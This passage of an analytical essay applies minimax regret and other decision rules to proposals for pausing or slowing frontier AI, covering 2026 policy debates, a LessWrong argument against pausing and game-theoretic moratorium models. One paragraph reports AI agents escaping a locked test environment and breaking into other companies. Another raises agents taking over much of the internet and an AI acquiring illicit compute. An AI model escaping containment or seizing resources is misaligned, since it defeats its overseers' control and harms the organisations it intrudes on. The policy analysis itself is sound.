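The payoff of 0 is also questionable, because it assumes that the government keeps pausing after its rivals cheat. The AI Futures Project argues in *How to pace the US frontier*, a blog post from August 2026, that the United States could speed up again if China were about to overtake it. If a government that noticed the cheating could restart soon enough to get a payoff of 10 in R, the pause's maximum regret would fall from 60 to 50, the same as for slowing. With payoffs slightly above 10 in R and slightly above 50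 in B, minimax regret would favor the pause. So the advice depends on how quickly the government could detect cheating and restart, but not on how likely the cheating is.

### States that hardly anyone believes in

Because minimax regret ignores probabilities, a pause that works in only one very unlikely state affects the recommendation as much as if that state were likely. Suppose H has a probability of 1 percent, and B and R are equally likely. The expected value is about 79 for racing, 47 for slowing and 26 for the pause. Minimax regret still recommends slowing, because racing scores 90 less than the pause in H. The recommendation would be the same if the probability of H were one in a billion.

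Adding more ways for the pause to fail doesn't change this. Suppose H comes in two versions. In one, the pause works as before. In the other, rivals build the dangerous system themselves, so the pause is worth only 20, while racing is still worth 0 and slowing 40. The maximum regrets are still 90 for racing, 50 for slowing and 60 for pausing. However many such failures are added, racing has a maximum regret of at least 90 as long as the pause works in one version of H.

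The obvious remedy is a plausibility screen that drops far-fetched states before applying the rule. Gardiner similarly requires that a threat be realistic before it justifies precaution. If the government drops H, racing has the best payoff in both remaining states, so it wins easily. If it drops R instead, slowing and the pause tie at 50.

Critics can object that a screen relies on probabilities. Calling a state far-fetched seems to mean it is very improbable, and minimax regret was meant for people who can't say how probable the states are. A defender can reply that a screen needs much less than a full set of probabilities. Someone may have no idea whether the chance of a disaster from AI is 10 or 60 percent and still be sure that an asteroid won't destroy every data centre next year.

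The reply is fair but doesn't help much here. With the payoffs in this example, racing has the highest expected value whenever the probability of H is below one third, however the remaining probability is split between B and R. Anyone who can put the probability of H below 1 percent can therefore recommend racing on expected value, without using a screen or minimax regret. Someone whose range for H extends above one third is not justified in dropping H.

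Cut-offs have their own problems. A cut-off of 1 percent counts a state with a probability of 1.1 percent in full and ignores one with a probability of 0.9 percent. The result also depends on how finely the states are divided. If H has a probability of 4 percent, it passes, but if an analyst divides it into five kinds of accident with a probability of 0.8 percent each, the cut-off excludes all five, although the danger is the same. Analysts could prevent this mistake by grouping states across which each option's payoff is the same before applying the cut-off.

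Advisers also screen options by likelihood, for example by striking out an international pause because there is only a 5 percent chance that rivals would sign. It would be better to list "offer a pause, and race if the rivals refuse" and treat the rivals' answer as part of the state of the world. But minimax regret would then give the 5 percent possibility full weight, because the rule can only count a possibility fully or ignore it.

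### Whose list it is

Whether a pause is realistic also depends on who would pause. The plan Amodei published in September 2026 has three steps, each with different decision makers. First, a company can act alone, as Anthropic did when it promised to give outside evaluators access similar to its employees'. Companies in democracies can then agree on safety standards and limits on the speed of progress, though some forms of coordination are legally difficult and would need government support. Finally, democratic governments can try to reach agreements with authoritarian ones.

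A company can stop its own work. In July 2026, AI agents made by OpenAI escaped from a locked test environment and broke into at least two other companies. Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, said the incident forced the company to pause training, according to Axios' *AI labs face prisoner's dilemma as momentum grows for safety slowdown* (2026). But OpenAI couldn't pause other companies' training. In a prisoner's dilemma, everyone would be better off if all held back, but each does better by continuing.

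Minimax regret can produce a similar conflict even if everyone has the same values. Suppose the conditional pause in the three-state example requires several governments to act together. A single government can then only race or slow, and under the rule it should race. The governments together have all three options, and under the rule they should slow. If each government applied the rule correctly on its own, they would all race, even though the rule favors slowing for the group.

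Changing the decision maker also changes the states. A single government can't control whether its rivals keep their agreements, so their behaviour belongs in the state, but a group that includes the rivals can partly choose that behaviour. If the members could bind themselves so firmly that R was impossible, slowing and the pause would tie, as in the case described above.

People on both sides confuse the options open to a single company with those open to governments acting together. Promising one company the benefits of a worldwide pause is as misleading as telling a meeting of governments that a pause is impossible because no company would stop alone.

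In November 2026, Amodei called stopping or pausing AI "both infeasible and undesirable". His reasons were that authoritarian states must not build AI first, that its benefits are great, and that he thinks it can be built safely. These are mostly reasons to give a pause low payoffs, and they don't show that a pause is infeasible. He added that Anthropic would stop if it came to believe safe AI was impossible, so stopping is evidently on Anthropic's own list of options. Presumably he thinks stopping everyone is infeasible.

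The AI Futures Project disagrees. In *Reacting to Dario's "We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2"*, Lifland (2026) argues that the best course is to pause AI research as soon as possible, partly to show China that the United States is serious, and then to negotiate an international slowdown. He would resume research only if the talks failed and China seemed determined to race, and then as slowly as possible without losing. In an August post, the group argues that the US government could already slow American companies with almost no preparation. If so, at least a temporary pause belongs on that government's list of options.

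It is less clear how long one government could pause without losing its lead. The AI Futures Project puts the American lead at about four to eight months, but estimates that China would need about a year to catch up if the United States halted, because much Chinese progress relies on American models and algorithms. Parrack (2026), in *Can the US Afford to Pace the Frontier?*, is more optimistic because the United States has about nine times as much computing power for AI as China. This disagreement concerns the payoffs when rivals carry on, so it should affect the numbers in the table without removing an option from it.

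### The proposals of 2026

The AI Futures Project's August post sets out four ways for the US government to slow frontier development. The simplest is a temporary pause, which the government could enforce by requiring companies to use all their computing power to serve customers. The group sees this as a stopgap until the government is ready for something more permanent. The government could then impose either the compute floors or the nine-month lag on models used for AI research, but not both. The most ambitious option is a limit on risk, for example a 1 percent chance of existential catastrophe per company per month, as estimated by outside assessors. The group considers this the best system if governments can run it well, but also the easiest to abuse if they can't.

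Amodei wants a slowdown rather than a halt. He thinks the 2023 calls for a pause made little sense because the models of the time were too weak to teach researchers much about the dangers of later ones. Today's models are much better to study, and he believes an extra year or two of safety work could greatly reduce the risk. He changed his mind about speed because AI had begun to contribute substantially to building its successors, and because the OpenAI incident suggested to him that a similar group of agents might be able to take over much of the internet within 6 to 12 months.

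His November essay adds an outline for legislation, including a waiting period of perhaps 60 to 90 days before a company could use a much stronger model to improve the next one. Anthropic promised to try a 14-day wait. The AI Futures Project has estimated how much several such measures would delay very powerful AI. The figure for a cap on capabilities research comes from *Pacing AI via Compute Reallocation* (Larsen and Dean, 2026).

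| Who acts | Measure | Estimated delay |
|---|---|---|
| One company | Postpone a large training run by six weeks | 2 to 3 days |
| One company | Wait 14 days before using new models for AI research | About 2 weeks |
| One government | Require a wait of 60 to 90 days | About 2 months |
| One government | Limit capability research to 15 percent of computing power | About a year |
| Several governments | Reach an international agreement | Years, possibly decades |

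The estimates are uncertain and concern slightly different milestones, but they differ enough to matter. A measure that delays danger by a few days is unlikely to be the best option in any state, so listing it would probably leave every other option's regret unchanged. An agreement that delays it by a decade could well be the best option if AI is dangerous, so listing it could greatly increase the other options' regret.

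The list was still changing in late 2026. In August, the AI Futures Project called a limit on risk the ideal system, but three months later it published an argument against a closely related approach. In *Safety-case-based pacing is not the right way to pace right now*, Westover (2026) points out that nobody knows how to make a convincing case that a highly capable model is safe. He expects commercial pressure to lead auditors to approve dangerous systems. Larsen and Dean prefer the cap on capability research, but concede that the year it would gain would most likely not be enough.

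Leicht (2026) argues in *Putting Pacing Into Practice* that the basic problem is that no one knows what "pacing" means in practice. This is a serious problem for any decision table, because nobody can assign payoffs to a policy without saying what it requires. A vague option can look good in every state simply because its supporters imagine a different version of it in each one.

Feasibility can also decide between options that are close in value. In *Comparing AI R&D compute caps and deployment lags* (2026), two members of the AI Futures Project find a cap on capability research similar to or slightly better than a deployment lag, and would support whichever proved much easier to enact. This is a sensible use of feasibility because it doesn't require them to remove either option from the list.

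### Can a government promise both safety and speed?

Some policies are possible only if the world turns out a certain way. Gan studies a regulator who wants to promise both that the monthly risk of catastrophe won't exceed a set level and that no advance in capability will arrive more than a year late. The one-year limit represents the lead over a rival. Whether the regulator can keep both promises depends on how productive safety research is, which nobody has measured.

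Without any safety research, the last and strongest model in Gan's scenario would pose about 57 times the permitted risk, so research must halve the risk almost six times. This would take about 17.2 months at the productivity Gan infers from the AI Futures Project's judgements, even if developers devoted all their computing power to safety. They have 30 months, because development takes 18 at full speed and the deadline allows 12 more. Safety research must therefore be at least 0.57 times (17.2/30) as productive as Gan infers for any policy to meet both the risk limit and the deadline.

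Productivity of 0.57 times the fitted value isn't enough to guarantee success, because developers who spent everything on safety would never build the next model. Gan therefore constructs a policy in which developers spend the first year only on safety research, then follow their original development path a year late. Computing power quadruples during that year, so they need an eighth of it for capability research instead of half, and can use the rest for safety. This policy fulfills both promises if productivity is at least 0.69 times the fitted value. At that level, the probability of catastrophe is 8 percent, compared with 75 percent at full speed in the fitted scenario. Customers would receive no service for 30 months. For values between 0.57 and 0.69, Gan doesn't settle whether any policy works.

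The fitted productivity comes from the AI Futures Project's guess that strict risk assessment would lower the chance of catastrophe from 75 to 40 percent. Gan notes that median estimates in surveys of AI researchers are only 5 to 10 percent, but a lower starting risk doesn't change the thresholds of 0.57 and 0.69 if the ceiling falls in proportion. The assumption that lessons from early models keep protecting people from later ones is more worrying. If half of this knowledge became useless, Gan's policy would need safety research more productive than the fitted value. Another assumption is that developers obey the rules.

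Gan's criterion is a worst-case guarantee that requires both promises to hold at every level of productivity the regulator can't rule out. It doesn't involve regret, so adding another policy to the list can't change whether a given policy passes. But it needs a plausibility screen, because no regulator can guarantee both a strict ceiling and a deadline if safety research might achieve almost nothing. Researchers could study how productive safety research is, which makes this screen easier to defend than a general feeling that some futures are far-fetched.

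It would be safer for a decision table to list a ceiling and a deadline as separate options, because a ceiling alone could delay the strongest models in one state and block them permanently in another. A regulator who insisted on the ceiling alone would delay development by 25 months if research were half as productive as the fitted value, and by 52 months if it were a quarter as productive. If research achieved nothing, the strongest models would never arrive.

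In *Technology Speed Limits*, Koh and Sanguanmoo look for a policy that works well whatever the developer knows or wants. Their regulator faces a firm that may know more than it does about a technology's dangers, and that gains more from success or suffers less from harm than society does. The regulator sets a maximum speed equal to how fast it would expand the technology itself, using only its own information. The limit changes as new information arrives, and the firm may always go slower.

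They prove that no other policy in their model, including taxes, gives society a higher expected payoff in the worst case across every way the firm might learn and every preference of the kind described. The main idea is that the firm is keener to expand than society is, so if it holds back, it has probably learned something that makes caution good for society too. The speed limit is also the only policy with this guarantee that the regulator never has reason to abandon, at least when there are finitely many levels of technology, which is an advantage over a plan to build first and pause later.

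This criterion is maximin applied to expected payoffs. It requires the regulator and the firm to share a probability that the technology is harmful, so it doesn't help someone who has no such probability. In the model, a single regulator can enforce the limit perfectly, and there is no foreign rival. Koh and Sanguanmoo leave monitoring and enforcement as open questions. Their result is a good reason to want a speed limit among the options, but it doesn't show that a government could impose one.

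### Asking for an option without choosing it

The employees who signed *Pacing the Frontier* in July 2026 wrote that society may need "the option to buy time". They asked the US government to support an international effort to develop tools for slowing automated AI research, but they didn't ask for a pause. Nolan (2026), in *More than 1,200 AI workers across Anthropic, DeepMind, OpenAI, and Meta*, describes this as a request for the means to slow down if it ever becomes necessary. Zvi Mowshowitz reports in *Frontier Lab Employee Open Letter* that OpenAI and Anthropic both endorsed the statement as companies.

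One such tool would be a regular, audited report on how each company uses its computing power. *Verified Compute Allocation Disclosures as a Foundational Governance Tool* (Lifland, 2026) argues that nearly every proposal short of switching off the chips depends on such reports. They wouldn't slow AI development by themselves, but they could make several other options available.

Minimax regret seems to give an odd reason against creating such options. In the three-state example, a government that can only race or slow can limit its maximum regret to 40 by racing. Once it can also pause, the lowest maximum regret it can achieve is 50, by slowing, so gaining an option has apparently made its position worse. This doesn't always happen, since adding "later" to racing and the permanent ban lowered the figure from 40 to 20. But expected value and maximin never produce such a loss, because the highest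 expected value and the highest worst payoff can only stay the same or rise when the list grows.

Adding the pause raises regret from 40 to 50 without making the government worse off in any ordinary sense. The government can still race or slow with exactly the same results as before, and racing into danger is still worth 0. Regret is higher only because the government could have done better by pausing. Comparing the 40 with the 50 is like comparing marks from two exams when the second has a higher maximum score.

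However, a government that follows the rule will slow instead of racing, which leaves it 45 points worse off in B and 20 points worse off in R, but 40 points better off in H. Someone who considers H very unlikely would therefore have reason to keep the pause off the list of a government that uses minimax regret. This seems to be an argument against using the rule, but a poor argument against having the option.

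A government wouldn't remove the regret by refusing to create the option to pause. If it could build the tools for a pause, then "build the tools and pause" is already one of its possible plans, and racing without the tools has a maximum regret of 90. The figure of 40 was correct only for a government with no way to make a pause possible.

The example also leaves out the main benefit of having an option in reserve, which is that the government may learn something before it has to decide. Suppose the tools cost nothing and a test for state H is wrong one time in ten. A government with the tools could pause if the test indicated danger and race otherwise. This plan's average payoffs are 95 in B, 81 in H and 54 in R, so its maximum regret is only 9. Without the tools, the government could only slow down after a warning. Its average payoff in H would be 36, which is 54 less than a pause would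 have achieved.

Two dangers raised by the AI Futures Project are better reasons to hesitate. An international agreement could leave large amounts of computing power unused, so that AI would advance extremely fast if the agreement collapsed. A government could also use subjective risk assessments to punish companies it disliked. When a government decides whether to build the tools, it should account for these dangers by lowering the payoffs of the plans that involve the tools.

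## A published argument that minimax regret rules out a pause

*Why I Think Pause is Impossible*, a 2026 LessWrong post, argues, partly by applying minimax regret, that no rational state could choose to pause, however dangerous it thought superintelligence was. The post calls pausing a "robustly dominated strategy". If it is right, the option to pause is worth little.

### The author's reasoning

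Most plans for a lasting pause assume that states will keep their word because they would lose the benefits of later cooperation if they cheated. This works only if states continue to deal with each other. The author expects superintelligence to end that, because past some level of capability the leader's advantage would reinforce itself until everyone else gave up, and nobody would be left to punish a state that cheated. Since every state can foresee this, each has a reason to cheat before the others do.

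The author doubts that monitoring would help. Everyone would notice a nuclear attack within minutes, and secret weapons programmes leak evidence that builds up over time, but a covert AI programme could look just like safety research until it crossed the threshold. In *Superintelligence Deterrence Has an Observability Problem*, Arnold (2025) makes the weaker claim that advocates of deterring superintelligence projects by sabotage understate how hard it would be for nations to observe each other's progress.

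The author then grants, for the sake of argument, that the game could continue and that states could verify a pause, and says that pausing would still be irrational. Nobody can pin down how likely a rival is to defect in secret, or how likely defection is to succeed, so a state should use minimax regret. Let V be the value of being the only power with superintelligence, S the value of the status quo, and L the loss if others catch the state defecting and respond with sanctions or military strikes. If losing to the rival is worth 0, the two maximum regrets are

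Pause: V − 0 = V

Defect: S − (S − L) = L

The author takes V to be "astronomically large" but finite and L to be much smaller, so defecting has the lower maximum regret. In a footnote, the author concedes that this is contestable if the penalty is something like a nuclear war.

The regret argument is meant to hold even if states could verify a pause, but it still assumes that nobody can rule out secret defection, which successful verification would do. So it depends on the earlier claim about monitoring and isn't a separate reason to reject a pause.

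### What "dominated" would require

Here is a hypothetical version with V = 100, S = 50 and L = 20, plus a third state that the post's regret calculation leaves out.

| Option | Rival cheats and wins | Rival complies and catches defection | Any superintelligence built now escapes control |
|---|---|---|---|
| Pause | 0 | 50 | 50 |
| Defect | 100 | 30 | 0 |

In the first state, the rival is cheating and will win unless the government wins first, so defecting has a payoff of 100. With only the first two states, the maximum regret is 100 for pausing and 20 for defecting, so defecting is the minimax regret choice.

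But pausing isn't dominated, because its payoff is 20 higher than that of defecting in the second state. If only these two states are possible, pausing has the higher expected value whenever the probability that the rival cheats and wins is below one in six. The author says a pause is rational only if this probability is very close to zero, but that is true only if V is vastly larger than L.

The post refers to maximum *expected* regret, which depends on how high the probability of successful cheating could be. If that probability could be anything from zero to b, the maximum expected regret is 100b for pausing and 20 for defecting, so pausing is better when b is below 20 percent, or below L/V in general.

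The result therefore depends mostly on the size of V. In an earlier essay, *The Jackpot Jinx or why Superintelligence Strategy is wrong*, the same author gave superintelligence a potentially infinite payoff. In the later post, the author rejects this and keeps V finite to avoid Pascal's mugging, where a tiny chance of a gigantic prize decides everything. But making V finite hardly solves the problem, because if V is a million times L, a state that can't rule out a two-in-a-million chance of successful cheating should still defect.

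### Can anyone know the odds?

The claim that nobody can pin down the probabilities comes from a companion essay, *Unprecedented Catastrophes Have Non-Canonical Probabilities*. The author calls a probability canonical if reasonable scientific frameworks would all give roughly the same figure from the available evidence. The chance of an extinction-level asteroid impact is canonical, because observations of orbits bear directly on it.

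The author argues that the chance of an AI catastrophe doesn't qualify, because the history of AI so far fits theories that predict disaster and theories that predict safety equally well. When two theories predict the evidence equally well, Bayes' theorem leaves their relative odds unchanged. New evidence can even increase disagreement. If a model finds many security flaws, one person may conclude that AI capabilities are growing faster than our ability to control them, while another may conclude that the warning will prompt governments to regulate.

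A commenter objected that both sides rely on claims about algorithms, economics and geopolitics that ordinary evidence can test. The author replied that even a large amount of evidence is useless unless the competing theories predict different things. This follows from Bayes' theorem, but whether the serious theories of AI risk predict the same things is an empirical question, and the author concedes in the same exchange that the theories differ in accuracy on some points.

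The essay is also mainly about the probability of an AI catastrophe, whereas the regret argument needs uncertainty about whether a rival would cheat. Someone who accepts the essay should put both uncertainties in the table, because it would be inconsistent to say that nobody can estimate the risk of losing control of AI and then leave out the state where that happens.

### Adding a state and an option

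Including the third state raises the maximum regret of defecting from 20 to 50, while that of pausing stays at 100. Defecting still has the lower maximum regret, so the author is right that, with these payoffs, taking loss of control seriously doesn't make pausing the minimax regret choice.

This result depends on treating defeat by a rival as no better than losing control of superintelligence. Suppose defeat is worth 30 and the status quo 75, with the other payoffs unchanged. The maximum regret is 70 for pausing and 75 for defecting, so minimax regret recommends pausing. People who think extinction is far worse than losing a geopolitical contest will probably prefer numbers like these.

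Now return to the original payoffs and add a conditional pause that inspectors verify. It pays 60 if the rival cheats, because inspectors give the government some chance to respond, and 50 if the rival complies. If any superintelligence built now would escape control, it pays 100, because waiting lets developers build a safe one. These are the maximum regrets:

| States considered | Pause | Defect | Verified pause | Recommendation |
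|---|---|---|---|---|
| First two | 100 | 20 | not offered | Defect |
| All three | 100 | 50 | not offered | Defect |
| First two | 100 | 20 | 40 | Defect |
| All three | 100 | 100 | 40 | Verified pause |

With these payoffs, the advice changes only if the government adds both the third state and the third option. The post's conclusion therefore depends on both its list of two options and its choice of states. The verified pause is also the best option in the full table under maximin, and under expected value if the three states are equally likely.

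The author uses the enormous value of superintelligence as an argument against pausing, but that value also counts against defecting. If a safe superintelligence would benefit everyone that much, building a dangerous one too early would lose that benefit. The regret from defecting is small only when the alternative is to keep the status quo forever.

The post ends with another option, which the author holds "loosely". The United States could open its AI development to Chinese firms, so that no single country reaches superintelligence first. The author presents this as a way to change the payoffs before anyone wins, but it also belongs on the list of options. Suppose joint development paid 70 in each of the first two states. Its maximum regret in those states would be 30, against 40 for defecting and 100 for pausing, so joint development would beat defecting under minimax regret even without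 a state where AI escapes control. If that third state were included and joint development paid 0 in it, joint development and defecting would tie with a maximum regret of 50.

### Whether time makes a pause better

One commenter on *Why I Think Pause is Impossible* objected that the AIs themselves might win, leaving no human winners. A pause would give people time to learn to manage the technical and social problems, which could reduce this risk. A state that understood this would have less reason to cheat, because it would lose along with everyone else. The commenter thought verification would be simple, though painful, as long as nobody built very advanced chip factories or giant data centres. But the commenter expected the temptation to cheat to return as safety improved, so the end of a pause would need careful coordination.

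The author accepted that V is a lottery and not a clear reward if the winner might suffer a catastrophe, but gave two main replies. The first is that verification would still fail, because inspectors couldn't tell whether a rival was using its computers for safety research or to defect. The author agreed that factories and data centres are much easier to check than software, but argued that the dangerous threshold is a level of capability, and that a breakthrough might let someone reach it with less computing power.

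The second reply is that nobody can measure safety progress well enough to agree on it. Even if the danger falls, some people will read the results as evidence of safety and others will read the same results as evidence against it. A pause would then give people "more time for genuine disagreement about whether the pause is working".

Each reply lowers a different payoff of the verified pause. Let a be its payoff if the rival cheats, and c its payoff if any superintelligence built now would escape control. When c is at least 50, the maximum regret is 100 − a for the verified pause and c for defecting, so the verified pause wins if a + c is more than 100. (This assumes that a is no more than 100 and that the other payoffs stay the same.)

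If the author is right only about measuring safety, c might fall to 50, the value of a pause that never ends. With a at 60, the verified pause still wins, because its maximum regret is 40 and defecting's is 50. If the author is right only about verification, c stays at 100 and the verified pause wins with any a above zero. Imperfect checks on chips could raise a above zero by slowing a cheat down. Defecting wins when the author is largely right about both, for example when a is 40 and c is 50. The maximum regret is then 60 for the verified pause and 50 for defecting.

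The author's companion essay also suggests a partial answer to the second reply. People who disagree about AI risk could agree in advance on a warning sign, such as an AI system acquiring $100 million of illicit computing resources on its own, and on what it would imply, so that they could learn something from whether it appeared. A pause with conditions set this way would still face hard cases, but it wouldn't have to wait for everyone to share one theory of AI.

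A third reply is harder to answer. The author worries that a pause would encourage the most reckless actors to defect, and that whichever of them won would be unusually likely to lose control of its AI. This is a strong argument against a weakly enforced pause, but it doesn't show that other states should defect too, because a second hurried project could increase the danger.

### When self-interest favours a moratorium

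Katzke and Futerman (2024) start from similar assumptions about power and survival but reach the opposite conclusion. In *The Manhattan Trap*, they argue that if superintelligence would give its owner a decisive military advantage and states care most about survival, racing towards it is extremely dangerous. They say a race would raise the risks of war between great powers and loss of control, and would undermine liberal democracy.

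In *Are we Doomed to an AI Race?*, Roussel, Lauwaert and colleagues (2026) work out when a self-interested country would accept a moratorium. Two of the seven authors are affiliated with the Future of Life Institute, which campaigns for a moratorium. In their model, two countries each choose to race or pause. Pausing removes the danger, while a country that wins after racing has a 15 percent chance of catastrophe. Either country can still win after both pause, so the moratorium in the model is closer to "later" than to "never".

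A safe win is worth 1, a safe loss is worth 1 − W, and a catastrophe costs both countries C. W measures the winner's advantage and ranges from 0 to 1, where 1 means that the winner takes everything. Racing also makes a country more likely to win, by an amount that depends on B = 0.15/σ, where σ measures uncertainty about the technology. If r is the rival's chance of winning when both countries make the same choice, a country does best to pause in these cases:

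If the rival pauses: C ≥ (W/0.15) × (1 − e^(−B)) × r − 1

If the rival races: C ≥ (0.85W/0.15) × (e^B − 1) × r − 1

For two equally capable countries, the formulas give the following minimum values of C.

| Winner's advantage W | Uncertainty σ | Pause if the rival pauses | Pause even if the rival races |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.1 | 1.59 | 8.86 |
| 0.7 | 0.1 | 0.81 | 5.91 |
| 1 | 0.2 | 0.76 | 2.16 |

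In the first row, both countries race if a catastrophe is less than 1.59 times as bad as a safe win is good. If it is more than 8.86 times as bad, both pause whatever the other does. Between those ratios, each country does what it expects the other to do, so the outcome depends on trust. A moratorium is easier to sustain when the winner's advantage is smaller or there is more uncertainty about the technology.

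The result can differ when one country is ahead. Suppose W is 1, σ is 0.1 and the leader would win 88 percent of the time if both countries made the same choice. When C is between about 1.35 and 3.56, the leader pauses whatever its rival does, and the rival races to overtake it.

Roussel and colleagues maximise expected utility, but one can apply minimax regret to their model by treating the rival's choice as the unknown state. For equally capable countries with W = 1 and σ = 0.1, pausing has the smaller maximum regret once C exceeds about 2.9. At C = 5, the maximum regret is 0.11 for pausing and 0.42 for racing. So complete ignorance about whether a rival will keep its word doesn't by itself make minimax regret favour defection, even with only two options. The payoffs also matter, and here they include a danger to the winner and a chance of winning safely after a pause.

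This calculation still assumes that the 15 percent risk and the chances of winning are known, which the LessWrong author would reject. Roussel and colleagues base the 15 percent on surveys of AI researchers, which they acknowledge are considerably uncertain. The model also leaves out changes over time and doesn't show that countries could verify a moratorium.

Governments probably do not currently see the danger as great enough. *The Selfish Moratorium*, a shorter account of the model from the Chair Ethics and AI at KU Leuven, says that investment and competitive rhetoric suggest the major powers still expect racing to bring more benefit than harm. It also argues that the perceived harm from losing control is rising, citing expert statements, new safety institutes and polls, including a 2023 survey in which 43 percent of respondents were at least somewhat concerned that AI could cause human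 extinction. Public worry is only indirect evidence of how a government would weigh a catastrophe against defeat.

Like the LessWrong post, the model gives each country only two options. Roussel and colleagues suggest adding a third, continuing development with more attention to safety, and expect it to be rational in some narrow circumstances. Because each country maximises expected utility, adding the third option wouldn't change how it ranked pausing and racing if its rival's choice were fixed. But the rival might choose the third option, and the country's best response to that could be different.

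## Whether dependence on the menu is a defect

Under minimax regret, adding an option that the government then rejects can change which of the other options it chooses. Critics think this disqualifies the rule, while some defenders think a rule should behave this way if it measures how far each option falls short of the best one available.

The objection goes back to the statistician Herman Chernoff, who in 1954 described cases in which minimax regret selects the third of four strategies, but selects the second if the fourth becomes unavailable. He considered this "very serious" because he thought an undesirable strategy should have no influence on the choice among the others. Manski (2008), in *Partial Prescriptions For Decisions With Partial Knowledge*, quotes the passage and points out that it is Chernoff's entire argument. Chernoff says how he feels a reasonable rule should behave, but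 doesn't show that anyone does worse by using minimax regret.

The general objection is that minimax regret violates the requirement, often named after Amartya Sen, that an option chosen from a menu must still be chosen when other options are removed. Stewart (2025), in *Deep Uncertainty and Incommensurability*, calls this contraction condition perhaps the most central one in the abstract theory of choice. The condition is hard to deny if choosing an option means judging it to be the best. If slowing is the best of the three options, it is better than racing, and it remains better when pausing is removed from the menu.

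### Can a rival exploit the rule?

Manski's complaint about Chernoff suggests what a better objection would look like. It would show that following the rule leads to a loss.

The usual way to show this is a "money pump". In the version Manski discusses, Pandora will pay a penny to swap an apple for an orange, another to swap the orange for a fig, and a third to swap the fig for an apple. A trader can repeat the cycle until Pandora is broke. This wouldn't work on the government in the three-state example, because its choices between pairs of options don't form a cycle. It prefers the pause to racing, racing to slowing, and the pause to slowing. But a rival that can offer a pause and then withdraw it could use a different money pump on the government.

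Suppose the government is racing, and any change of policy costs it 1 point in every state. These are the maximum regrets after each of the rival's moves, including that cost:

| Rival's move | Race | Slow | Conditional pause | Government's choice |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Offers a pause | 89 | 50 | 61 | Slow |
| Withdraws the offer | 41 | 44 | not offered | Race |

The government ends up with the policy it started with, but 2 points worse off in every state. The rival can then repeat the offer, and ten rounds would leave the government 20 points worse off. The loss could come from passing and repealing laws, hiring and dismissing inspectors, and leaving data centres idle, so nobody has to collect any money. Minimax regret would even justify giving up almost 22.5 points to switch to slowing and almost 2.5 to return to racing, a loss of nearly 25 points a round.

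The pump works only if the government stops measuring regret against the pause once the rival withdraws that option. If the government kept measuring regret against the pause, it would go on slowing and lose only the first point.

The pump also works only if the government fails to foresee the later trades. Manski says that Pandora's troubles come from an inability to look ahead or learn from the past, and that someone who knows more trades are coming should treat them all as one decision. Suppose the government expects the rival to withdraw the offer, and knows that it would itself then go back to racing. Slowing now would amount to racing with 2 points less, which is worse than continuing to race. That leaves racing, with a maximum regret of 89, and the pause, with a maximum regret of 61, so the government accepts the pause while it can, which stops the pump if acceptance binds the rival.

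Foresight therefore protects the government from a sure loss, but it has still been steered into accepting a pause that it would have rejected if it could have trusted itself to keep slowing.

Whoever controls the list has some power over any decision maker, since an official can always prevent racing by leaving it off. But if choices satisfy the contraction condition, removing an option changes the outcome only if that option would have won, and people are likely to notice when the favourite is missing. Under minimax regret, removing an option that nobody was going to choose can also change the outcome. This seems a stronger objection to minimax regret than the money pump.

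### Regret as distance from the best achievable

Savage compared options within each state because he thought a payoff means little until we know what else was achievable. If AI is dangerous, racing falls 40 points short of the best option when the only alternative is slowing, and 90 points short when a pause is possible. On this view, racing is a bigger mistake when the government could have paused, so its regret should rise when a pause becomes available.

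Manski adds a principle he calls "respect for actuality": advice should help people do well in the choice they actually face. A government that can pause has three options, so what it would have done with only two is irrelevant. Manski finds the usual arguments for consistency across menus surprisingly weak. Savage, for instance, wanted such conditions "to police my own decisions for consistency", but admitted that he could not say much about why consistency is desirable.

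Manski also argues that choices can look inconsistent and still be sensible. A farmer has three fields. The first can take corn or soy, the second soy or nothing, and the third corn or nothing. In one state corn earns 2 per field and soy loses 1, and in the other the payoffs are reversed. If the farmer plants corn in the first field and soy in the second, and leaves the third empty, the total is 1 in either state. The farmer has chosen corn over soy, soy over nothing, and nothing over corn, which is a cycle. Yet both maximin and minimax regret recommend this plan or its mirror image, because both plans spread the risk.

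The example will mainly persuade people who already accept such rules. Planting soy in the second field and corn in the other two earns 3 or 0, and planting soy in the first two and corn in the third earns 0 or 3. Whatever the probabilities, one of these plans has an expected profit of at least 1.5, compared with 1 for the plan that spreads the risk.

Manski thinks rationality requires only that people avoid dominated options, and he regards minimax regret as one reasonable rule among several. None of the three options in the AI example dominates another, so by his standard racing, slowing and pausing are all rational. This defence answers the charge that a government using minimax regret is irrational, but it gives the government no particular reason to follow the rule when a change in the list of options changes its advice.

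Manski acknowledges that regret measures each option against "ideal points" that combine the best payoffs from different options. In the three-state example these are 100, 90 and 60, and no single policy offers all three. The best payoff is "achievable" with certainty only for a government that knows the state in advance. Manski doesn't consider this a reason to reject the rule, but a critic can fairly ask why racing should be penalized for doing worse than a pause that the government would turn down.

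Respect for actuality helps against one kind of steering, in which an official leaves a feasible pause out of a briefing paper. The principle concerns the options a government really has, so the official has misdescribed the choice. It helps less when people disagree about whether the pause is feasible.

Nehring (2009), in *Coping Rationally with Ambiguity*, gives another defence of menu dependence. He accepts the contraction condition for judgements about which option is best. But he argues that people who can't compare their options on the evidence may still have to decide which choice has the most balanced support, and the answer can depend on what other options are available.

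Nehring's example is a version of Pascal's wager with many jealous gods. A secular life is worth −10 if any god exists and 0 if none does. Following a faith is worth 9 if its god exists, −11 if another god exists and −1 if there is no god. With more than 20 equally credible faiths, picking one at random is worse on average than a secular life, whether or not a god exists. Since there is no reason to favour any particular faith, he recommends the secular life. If the state banned every faith but one, nobody would have to pick a faith arbitrarily, and the argument would no longer apply.

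Minimax regret also gives different results in the two situations. With all the faiths available, it selects a secular life, which has a maximum regret of 19, compared with 20 for any one faith. With only one faith allowed, it selects that faith, which has a maximum regret of 1, compared with 19 for a secular life.

It is reasonable for the alternatives to matter here, but that doesn't lead specifically to minimax regret. Nehring's rule scores an option in each state by where its payoff falls between the worst and best payoffs of the undominated options, then picks the option whose lowest score is highest. If the government can randomise and knows nothing about the likelihood of the three states, it should toss a coin between racing and pausing under this rule. Nehring expects the rule to prove too simplistic.

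### Does a new treaty offer bring information?

Sen (1993), in *Internal Consistency of Choice*, argues that the idea of internal consistency is "essentially confused", because nobody can tell whether choices are consistent without knowing the person's objectives, values or norms. One of his examples is a dinner guest who politely leaves the last apple in the bowl but would take one if there were two. Kalai and colleagues mention another guest, who always takes the second-largest slice of cake. Both guests violate the contraction condition without being confused.

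These examples don't justify minimax regret. Taking the last apple is a different act from taking one of two, because it is rude. Once the description includes the rudeness, the guest's choices are consistent. In the three-state example, by contrast, the advice reverses even though racing and slowing have the same consequences on both menus.

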